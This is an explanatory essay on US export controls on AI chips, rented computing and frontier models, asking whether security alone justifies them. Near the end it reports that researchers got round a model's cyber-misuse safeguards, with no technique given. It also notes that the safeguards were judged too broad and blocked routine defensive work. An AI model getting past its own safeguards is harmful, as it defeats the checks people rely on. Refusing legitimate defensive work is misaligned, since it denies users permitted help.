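# Can restrictions on frontier AI be justified on security grounds alone?

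## What is being restricted, and what "on security grounds alone" can mean

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train them on large clusters of specialised chips and sell access to them to businesses, researchers and the public. Over the past few years, governments have begun to restrict who may buy those chips, who may rent computing power and, most recently, who may use particular models. Some developers also voluntarily withhold certain capabilities. The United States has written some of the most detailed rules, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

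Officials usually give national security as the reason for restricting frontier AI. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a set of rules from the last days of the Biden administration, cites an intelligence assessment that AI models could enable advanced military applications, support offensive cyber operations, assist mass surveillance and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. The same passage says these models could also widen access to healthcare, education and food. Restricting chips or models tends to limit both the harmful and the beneficial uses, which is why people dispute whether security alone can justify it.

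### What governments and developers can restrict

A government can intervene at several points in the supply chain behind an AI model. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) addresses the earliest, the machinery that makes chips. Next come the chips themselves, and then rented computing, where a company in one country pays a data centre in another to run its work on chips that stay there. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS used to advise that such a service fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. In November 2026, BIS extended its licensing to data centres that rent computing on a large scale to companies based in China and other listed countries.

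Training a model on such chips produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can still let outsiders use the model over the internet, and either the developer or a government can restrict that use. Export and visa rules also restrict the spread of some technical knowledge, such as chip designs, training methods and engineers' know-how. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) lists the vetting of foreign students and workers among ten tools the US government could use on AI, along with limits on foreign investment and secrecy orders on patents.

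A state acting alone can keep an item from a buyer only if no one else will sell it. The export-control chapter of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title includes Congress's statement that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective. States therefore usually coordinate their controls with allies. The National Academies, the US scientific academies, explain that the United States and its allies set up a Coordinating Committee, CoCom, in 1949 because American controls would have achieved little if the same goods were freely sold elsewhere. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) describes two looser arrangements. Suppliers of a dangerous technology can coordinate what they sell and to whom, or all the countries concerned, including buyers, can agree on rules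 of acceptable use and ways to check compliance.

Developers also restrict their own models without a treaty or statute requiring it. Anthropic, a leading American developer, built safeguards against cyber misuse into its model Fable 5, and the company says many users found them too broad.

### The basic terms of export control

An export control requires government permission, called a licence, before a good, software or technology goes to a foreign place or person. For example, a firm that wants to ship an advanced chip to a buyer in China applies to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The firm should expect a refusal if BIS applies a presumption of denial, but it has a real chance of approval under case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case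 review.

Most of the items in dispute are dual-use. The U.S. Code defines a dual-use item as one with both civilian applications and military, terrorism, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement-related applications. The same chip can train one model to read hospital scans and another to pick out targets in drone footage.

Under US law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts as an export, which officials call a deemed export. If a professor in California shows the specifications of a controlled device to a doctoral student from abroad, that counts as an export to the student's country of nationality. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory in California, includes conversation and hands-on training among the acts that can count.

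The deemed export rule does not apply to permanent residents or, according to BIS's *What is a deemed export?*, to fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The bureau still names universities among the typical users of deemed export licences, so some of the burden of controlling knowledge falls on domestic laboratories.

### Hosted and open-weight models

The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it controls. A user sends a question through a web page or a program and receives only the answer. The developer can refuse customers, filter and log requests, and withdraw the model altogether. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models for everyone in response to an order barring foreign nationals from using them, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

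An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Those who do, such as a university department, can run the model on their own machines, retrain it on their own data and keep using it even if the developer later regrets releasing it. A government can still forbid the next release, but it has no practical way to recall the copies people have already downloaded.

This difference also affects what a control on closed models can achieve. The January 2025 rules covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that BIS believed no model had yet met. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the bureau exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one. The second exemption makes sense on security grounds, since withholding a model protects nobody from a rival who can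 download a better one. BIS has since dropped the control on weights entirely, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, similarly recommended that officials track the capability gap between open and proprietary models, and measure the evidence against set thresholds, before changing the government's approach to open models.

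### Three readings of the question

People who argue over whether restrictions can be justified "on security grounds alone" often mean different claims. These claims are independent of one another, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing them.

The phrase can describe a motive, meaning that the government restricts the item only for the sake of security. In 2023, *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen* described US measures toward China as "motivated solely by our concerns about our security and values". Strictly taken, that sentence contains a second motive, because Yellen included human rights under values. Motives are also hard to verify from outside. Fischer and colleagues list two for export controls on AI: to undermine a rival's use of the technology for national security and to weaken its AI and chip industries. An official who wants the second may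 sincerely believe that it serves the first. Agencies within a government also do not always agree. BIS described its November 2026 rule as written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale took this as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue it.

On the sufficiency reading, a sound security reason justifies a restriction no matter how much harm the restriction does. Yellen also came close to this view when she said the government would not compromise on its security concerns even when they forced trade-offs with its economic interests. But the policy Congress wrote into the U.S. Code permits export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary. Congress also told officials to continually evaluate how the controls affect American leadership in science and industry, and to avoid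 harming that leadership. Officials must therefore consider the economic impact, but the statute doesn't specify how much weight to give it, so they can find the harm large and impose the control anyway.

On the scope reading, security is the only criterion that decides which chips, models, countries and users a restriction covers. Yellen seems to have rejected this reading, since she promised measures narrow in scope and calibrated to limit spillovers into other areas. Narrowness alone is little evidence that other criteria were used, because an official concerned only with security would also leave out items that pose no danger. But if officials leave out an item that poses some danger because it has great civilian value, security is not their only criterion.

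The licence policy of January 2026 shows how a restriction can pass on one reading and fail on another. Suppose BIS requires a licence for these chips solely to keep computing power from China's armed forces, so that its motive is security alone. The conditions published with the policy in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, still cap shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. Another condition protects manufacturing capacity for American users. If American customers double their orders, the permitted sales to China also double, although each chip is as useful to a Chinese military laboratory as it was before. The policy fails on the scope reading because American demand helps set the amount.

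A defender of the cap can reply that security depends on the American lead in computing power, and that a ratio preserves a lead better than a fixed number would. The U.S. Code lends this some support, since Congress wrote that national security itself requires leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. But almost any commercial interest of a technology company can then count as a security interest, and the word "alone" no longer excludes anything. The question is only worth asking if security means protection against military threats and serious attacks, with industrial strength included where someone can show how it contributes to that protection.

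Other cases are harder to classify. In its November 2026 rule on rented computing, BIS exempted qualifying commercial recommender systems that do not generate content, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). These systems suggest products in an online shop or posts on social media. One could defend the exemption because such systems pose little danger or because a ban would cost legitimate business too much. Only the first reason is compatible with the scope reading, and the text of an exemption may not show which reason its drafters had.

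### Security against a rival state and security against misuse

"Security" also covers two different aims. One is to keep a rival state from gaining military strength. The other is to keep anyone, including a citizen acting alone, from using AI to do grave harm. The U.S. Code includes both, with one clause covering the military potential of other countries and others covering terrorism, weapons proliferation and attacks on critical infrastructure. BIS combined the two aims in a single paragraph of its 2025 rules.

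Rivalry with another state and misuse by individuals call for different restrictions. A government that fears a rival state worries about how many chips the rival can assemble, how soon it can train a comparable model, and how widely its forces can use the result. It makes sense to check buyers' nationality and ownership, and a small purchase by a foreign civilian hardly matters. A person who wants help with a pathogen or a cyberattack may need only one account and a few evenings, and may live in the same city as the developer. Limits on chip exports would not stop that person. Filters on dangerous requests, identity checks and monitoring might, though they would do little to slow a foreign army that trains its own models. Protecting model weights from theft is one of the few measures that clearly serves both aims.

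Whether a technology should be restricted can depend on what the restriction is meant to achieve. Gallagher and colleagues assessed five emerging technologies and found that withholding looked both feasible and desirable for the United States in only one case, hypersonic flight, and only if the aim was to limit how many countries acquire it. China and Russia already had advanced programmes, so for them the researchers favoured arms control and confidence-building measures. Restrictions on AI can also use a method that does not suit their aim. Anthropic understood the June 2026 order to stem from a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, but the order distinguished between users by nationality, which does not affect who can use such a technique.

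### Four views

Some hold that the dangers are so grave that a sound security case is enough to justify a restriction, even if it reduces sales and slows research. Others accept the security aim but want officials to weigh each restriction's benefits against its harm to commerce and science, and to drop it where the harm is too great. A third group sees selling American chips and models widely as itself a security aim, because it keeps other countries building on American technology rather than a rival's. Advocates of open access argue that models anyone can obtain and study benefit science, help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, and keep other states from depending on a few foreign suppliers.

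## How controls on chips and rented computing are drawn

The American controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence for any sale of leading AI chips to China and said it would normally refuse one. According to Lawfare's *What's in the Commerce Department's Recent Export Controls*, BIS said that China's armed forces could use AI to plan, supply and command operations faster, and that Chinese weapons designers were already using advanced computing to work on nuclear and hypersonic weapons. BIS also objected to the use of AI to monitor Chinese citizens, which is a human-rights reason more than a military one.

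A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had said that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. It had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals.

The ban covered every buyer in China, so both online shops and missile laboratories needed a licence. It also covered chips made outside the United States if the manufacturer used American technology or equipment, which every chip factory does. Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* explains that BIS had to apply its controls abroad because factories elsewhere make these chips and, since businesses use them so widely, no other country controlled them.

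### How BIS measures a chip

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. TPP counts how many of these steps the chip can do each second, in trillions, and adjusts for the length of the numbers in bits:

TPP = 2 × (multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions) × (bit length)

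The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips in dispute, rates its H100 at about 989.5 trillion steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. The H100 runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

In October 2022, BIS required a licence only for chips that scored at least 4,800 on this scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition had a security rationale, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the chips idle. But Nvidia soon began selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower links and kept most of the calculating power.

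BIS closed that route a year later. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how BIS dropped the link-speed test and adopted performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a manufacturer could cut one powerful chip into several weaker ones and sell them together. The H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is roughly 19.4. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of only 3,958, well under 4,800, but the same density.

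| Rule | Data-centre chips that need a licence |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes per second |
| October 2023, main category | TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 |
| October 2023, lower category (the exporter may be able to notify BIS instead) | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

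BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) attributes these changes to the need to keep China from obtaining technology that would modernise its military. The density test fits that explanation because it accounts for what a buyer could do with many chips together. The decision to keep the threshold at 4,800 while American chips improved also fits. Nvidia's B300 now scores about 54,000, more than eleven times the threshold, and keeping the threshold fixed lets that gap grow, as Sullivan wanted.

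Some of the 2023 changes are harder to attribute to security alone. BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop China from buying through intermediaries, but according to Mondaq it also promised to look favourably on certain applications where foreign firms sold competing products. That protects American sales, but it also gives up little security, since the customer could buy from those firms anyway.

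### Gaming chips

Graphics cards for video games do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, and the most powerful ones exceed the 4,800 threshold, but BIS regulates them less strictly. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres needs no licence under the 2023 thresholds if it scores below 4,800, whatever its performance density. For a stronger one, the exporter may be able to notify BIS instead of applying for a licence. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes the procedure for China, in which the exporter files a notice and waits 25 days for an answer. BIS dropped the notice requirement for a group of less sensitive countries in April 2024.

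Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, scores about 5,285. After the 2023 rule, the company released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, that scores about 4,700.

In the advance copy of the 2023 rule, BIS wrote that it had tried not to interfere unduly with commercial trade. There is also a security case for leniency towards gaming cards, since they have less memory and slower links than data-centre chips and are awkward to combine into a large cluster. But the exception depends on what the maker designs and advertises the chip for, so two equally powerful chips can fall under different rules. To that extent, BIS seems to have weighed the harm to an ordinary consumer market against a small risk.

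### The AI Diffusion Rule's limits for the rest of the world

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control where advanced chips went worldwide through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Buyers in 18 allied and partner countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive chips without an individual licence. Buyers in most other countries could expect approval up to a national cap. Those in China and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect refusal.

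The rule also let any one buyer outside the embargoed countries receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. BIS justified this by saying that such small amounts posed no significant security risk. The White House added that the great majority of chip orders were this small, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. Among the chip rules described here, this is the closest officials came to giving a scientific reason for an exception.

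Large cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, but they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. A security official might want this rule because allies can guard chips better, but it would also have kept investment and jobs in those countries.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after complaints from industry and allied governments. It formally removed the rule in November 2026.

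### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 thresholds were published, and its specifications show how close to the limits a company can build a chip. Its total processing performance is 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the lower category begins. Its performance density is about 2.9, and a density of 3.2 would have put it in that category even at its current performance.

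The H20 is slow at training for its size but has fast memory, and memory speed largely determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model. TPP leaves out memory. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 after all, because Chinese buyers might put the chip into a supercomputer. The notice covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. The new requirement had a security reason and corrected for a weakness in TPP.

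Security does not easily explain what the government did next. In July, it assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences, and in August officials said they expected 15% of the revenue. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. A chip is equally useful to an army whether or not its seller has paid a share to the Treasury, so the charge can at most reduce the risk by raising the price and discouraging a few sales.

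The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times the H20's, and more memory than the H100. In January 2026, BIS moved it and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X, sold by Nvidia's main American competitor, AMD, has a TPP of 20,919, just under the limit. Officials probably set the limit to include chips already on the market.

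Some of the conditions on these sales are plainly about security. According to the Federal Register, the sale must not breach the rules on military users, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test each shipment before export to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller claims. Other conditions, including the cap at half of American sales and those on American supply discussed above, protect domestic customers.

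In December 2025, President Trump announced that the payment would rise to 25%. The government collects it through a separate tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States. Factories in Taiwan make these chips, but they must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, so the tariff applies to them.

Few H200s had reached China by early 2026. Nvidia told investors in February that the American government had approved small amounts for Chinese customers, but that the company had not yet earned revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Both governments had to agree to each sale, and China had its own reasons to prefer domestic chips.

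### Rented computing

A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent one. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. Some of the chips were probably smuggled into China, but many did not have to be, because the customers could use them over the internet.

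BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this. Its main part is an end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on what an item will be used for, or for whom. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese firm's German subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese.

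BIS justifies the control on security grounds, saying companies could use this much computing power to train or run models that help with weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It promises to review licence applications case by case and allows none of its usual exceptions.

Much of the rule is there to prevent evasion:

- A customer from an unlisted country brings the requirement into play if it uses the computing power to train models for a listed-country company or to supply models to one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out.
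- Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its capacity between sites.
- The supplier must obtain details of how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns them. If the centre refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.
- The requirement continues after delivery. A data centre that starts renting to covered companies a year later needs its own licence.

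BIS can also send an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company for particular goods or customers.

Operators that already served such companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and names the threshold as an obvious subject for industry's comments. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), published on 3 December, describes the rule as BIS first issued it.

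The new requirement does not cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company can rent a thousand H100s in Virginia without triggering it, but renting the same chips in Malaysia would trigger it. This difference has no evident commercial or scientific purpose, and security hardly explains it, except that American authorities can more easily monitor a data centre at home. The most likely reason is legal, since BIS regulates exports and a chip that stays in Virginia has not been exported.

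### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

Each H100 counts for 15,832 towards the threshold of 12,000,000, so a data centre can provide covered companies with up to 757 of them and stay below it. With eight chips per server, it takes 95 servers to exceed the threshold, and these draw about one megawatt at full load. BIS's guidance of May 2025 had told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts.

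DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The 758-chip cluster could do that much computing in roughly five months. It could also run V3 for many users at once. One copy of the model needs about 670 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than a single server has, so two servers can hold one copy and the whole cluster can hold 47. Adapting an existing open-weight model to a new task, such as reading X-rays or finding vehicles in satellite images, usually takes far less computing than training V3.

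A developer with 758 H100 chips could not train a frontier model in any useful time. Each H100 can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the developer achieves 40% of that, a common figure for large training runs, the chips perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights, would take more than ten years.

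The threshold therefore makes little sense if the aim is only to stop the training of frontier models. It makes more sense if BIS also wants to limit how widely Chinese companies can run existing models, which the rule's text does mention. But the lower BIS sets the threshold, the more ordinary business it restricts, since a bank's customer-service model can run on the same 758 chips as a military planning tool.

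BIS's counting method also leaves gaps. As WilmerHale describes it, BIS adds up all the computing power that covered companies receive at one data centre or a linked group of centres. Ten Chinese firms that rent 80 H100s each would together push an operator over the threshold, but a single firm that rents 700 from each of two unconnected operators would not, even though it controls far more computing power than any of the ten. BIS may have chosen this method because a supplier can check what one data centre provides much more easily than what one customer rents around the world. BIS's reading of an older control closes part of the gap by requiring a licence whenever a covered company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

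### Recommender systems

A data centre can exceed the threshold without a licence if covered companies use the computing power only for commercial recommender systems and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems may only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and may not generate anything new. BIS states that such systems "do not pose the same national security threat".

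This is a security reason, but it is less certain whether it holds. The same chips can rank products or train a language model, and the supplier relies largely on the data centre to notice a change in use. BIS also names disinformation among the dangers that justify the rule, and systems that rank posts on a social network determine what millions of people read. If BIS considered that risk and accepted it for the sake of online trade, the exclusion rests partly on commercial grounds.

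### The five added countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS says these countries present a higher risk of chips being diverted to prohibited users. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls when reviewing applications. BIS has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, so it is prepared to use a trade penalty for a security purpose.

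Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. BIS's summary lists only the other five. The Emirates already belonged to a group of countries for which BIS required licences in 2023, which may explain the difference.

Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement, provided the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on what it shipped and to whom. If an American cloud company and a Malaysian one each order 500 H100s for neighbouring data centres in Johor, the Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a licence and wait, while the American company's supplier only has to report the shipment.

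There is a security case for this exemption, because an American parent has much to lose under American law and investigators can reach its staff and records. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, and BIS's press release on the rule describes the worldwide adoption of American technology as a government commitment. A rule meant only to prevent diversion could have offered the same terms to any company with a good compliance history and accounts open to inspection. BIS made no such exemption from the end-use control on data centres, so the American company in Johor still needs a licence if it rents enough computing power to Chinese firms.

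The rule also covers a third way to obtain computing power, which is to design a chip and have a foreign factory make it. BIS narrowed the ways such a factory can show that an advanced chip falls outside the controls, and made a licence requirement depend on who designed the chip. Holland & Knight warns that this will immediately disrupt Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved, although Israel is an American partner.

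### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control the export, re-export and transfer of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale points out that BIS had advised that rented computing fell outside its rules, and that it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill.

BIS avoids part of the problem by regulating the hardware. When a supplier ships chips to a data centre in Malaysia knowing that it will rent them to a Chinese company, the shipment is an export. BIS has long restricted exports based on their intended use, so this part of the rule looks fairly secure.

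It is harder to tell whether the controls cover chips that are already in place. BIS argues that a change from a permitted to a prohibited use counts as a transfer within the country, even if nobody moves the chip. Its regulations do define a transfer to include a change of use or user. A data-centre operator could answer that it is still the user and still uses the chips to sell computing power, and that only its customers have changed. WilmerHale adds that BIS does not say which prohibition its 90-day licences would lift for existing operators.

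Since October 2023, BIS has required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" based in China. In its most disputed claim, BIS now says that these words always covered a Chinese company that remotely used most of a data centre's computing power, and it tells companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments contestable. The National Law Review notes that BIS said in 2025 that it would not enforce AI model restrictions that would have limited such remote computing services, so companies could reasonably think them lawful.

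BIS's support for the bill suggests that it doubted its own authority, though agencies also back bills to settle disputes they expect to win. Courts may not decide soon whether BIS has that authority, because Congress exempted export controls from the statute companies usually use to challenge federal regulations. An operator would have to argue on narrower grounds.

### The exceptions and the reasons given for them

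The last column gives the reason officials stated, which need not be the only one they had.

| Exception | What it allows | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips not meant for data centres (2023) | Gaming and similar chips below 4,800 TPP without a licence; some stronger ones after notice to BIS | A general aim not to interfere unduly with commercial trade |
| Allied countries (January 2025, never enforced) | Advanced chips for 18 allies and partners | Lower-risk trade should continue and AI's benefits should spread |
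| Small orders (January 2025, never enforced) | Up to 26,900,000 TPP per buyer each year | Such amounts pose no significant security risk |
| Manufacturing (January 2025, kept in 2026) | Chips sent to private companies outside the embargoed countries for development, production or storage | Same as for allied countries |
| Commercial recommender systems (November 2026) | Rented computing above 12,000,000 TPP, if the exporter reports it | They pose less of a security threat |
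| US-headquartered recipients (November 2026) | Chips for the five added countries, if the supplier reports monthly | None in the rule's summary |

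## How controls on models and access to them are drawn

Controls on chips and rented computing affect AI models indirectly, by limiting the computing power available to train and run them. The United States has also restricted models directly. In January 2025, it required a licence for copies of the most powerful models' weights. In June 2026, it restricted the use of two specific models, even by people without a copy of the weights.

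### The 2025 control on model weights

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a developer needed a licence to send unpublished weights abroad if it had used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model. Developers commonly estimate that number with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

A model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. DeepSeek reports that its V3 model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold.

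A threshold based on training compute is easy to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts. But it doesn't measure what the finished model can do, which is where the danger comes from. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations and stay under the limit. BIS's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open-weight model addressed the opposite error, where a model crosses the threshold without adding any danger.

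Companies with headquarters in the United States or one of 18 allied countries and territories could receive controlled weights without a licence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would refuse a licence to everyone else by default, according to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025). The rule also covered weights that a developer trained abroad on chips subject to US export controls.

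The exception for allied companies came with security conditions, listed in AGORA's copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The recipient had to vet its staff, keep the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave them. If a connection was fast enough for someone to copy the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a specific, reviewed function, such as answering users' questions. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second. These conditions clearly serve security, and they protect the weights from thieves of any nationality.

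BIS did not try to stop foreigners from using the models. Under its guidelines for approved data centres abroad, offering access to a model over the internet was "not prohibited", and would be prohibited only if the United States imposed equivalent limits at home. A bank in Poland, which was not among the 18, could expect to be refused a controlled model's weights but could still pay to use the model online.

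The exemption for open-weight models is harder to explain on security grounds, since it also let developers publish new and more dangerous models without a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that American export rules generally leave out widely disseminated software, and traces this to the constitutional protection of free access to information. If that is why BIS exempted publication, a civil liberty helped determine what the control covered, and the control fails the scope reading. BIS also did not claim security as its only motive, since its official summary justified the controls by "national security and foreign policy interests" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

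BIS never enforced the control on weights, and it removed the entry along with most of the rule on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster reports. The government had already restricted two models by another method.

### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against cyber misuse, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and that the government learned of their report.

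On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reprints this wording from Bloomberg, which obtained the letter. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter also threatened criminal charges.

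The export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or a company incorporated elsewhere. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's employees in the United States. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

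| Date | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Back for US organisations on a government-approved list |
| 30 June | Licence requirement ends; access returns worldwide the next day | Licence requirement ends; Anthropic continues to discuss wider access with the government |

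Of the American restrictions described so far, the one in Lutnick's letter comes closest to resting on security alone. The letter's central sentence makes no exceptions for allies, science or ordinary business, so a cancer laboratory in London needed the same licence as a Chinese intelligence agency. The chip rules, by contrast, have exceptions for gaming cards, small orders and online recommendations.

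The government gave little public evidence for the order. Anthropic said at the time that the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern. On 18 June, four members of Congress put twelve questions to Lutnick in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They wanted to see the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether officials had tested other models against the same standard, whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and what it would take to lift the restriction.

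### How serious was the bypass?

The government and Anthropic disagree about both the danger and the company's response to it. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness". The official said that Anthropic did not take the request to fix the problem seriously, that officials lost trust in it, and that they believed it could have avoided the export controls by engaging more deeply. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything.

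Both sides spoke anonymously about private calls, so it is hard to tell whose account is right. The technical dispute over what the bypass exposed is easier to assess. Fox Business reported that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic says it exposed none of the abilities unique to that model and allowed only routine defensive work that the safeguards block as a precaution.

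Anthropic also ran the same tasks on other models and found that weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model tested could do that too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

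If these tests are right, the order couldn't keep the demonstrated abilities from China, since a Chinese model already had them. BIS had accepted the same reasoning in its 2025 exemption for weaker closed models. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was preparing to go public, and the tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, an official could reasonably worry that someone who had got past the safeguards once would get further on the next attempt. Anthropic itself says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such techniques.

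Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards in place before and after the incident and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order. Their view would still be compatible with a brief precautionary halt during the testing.

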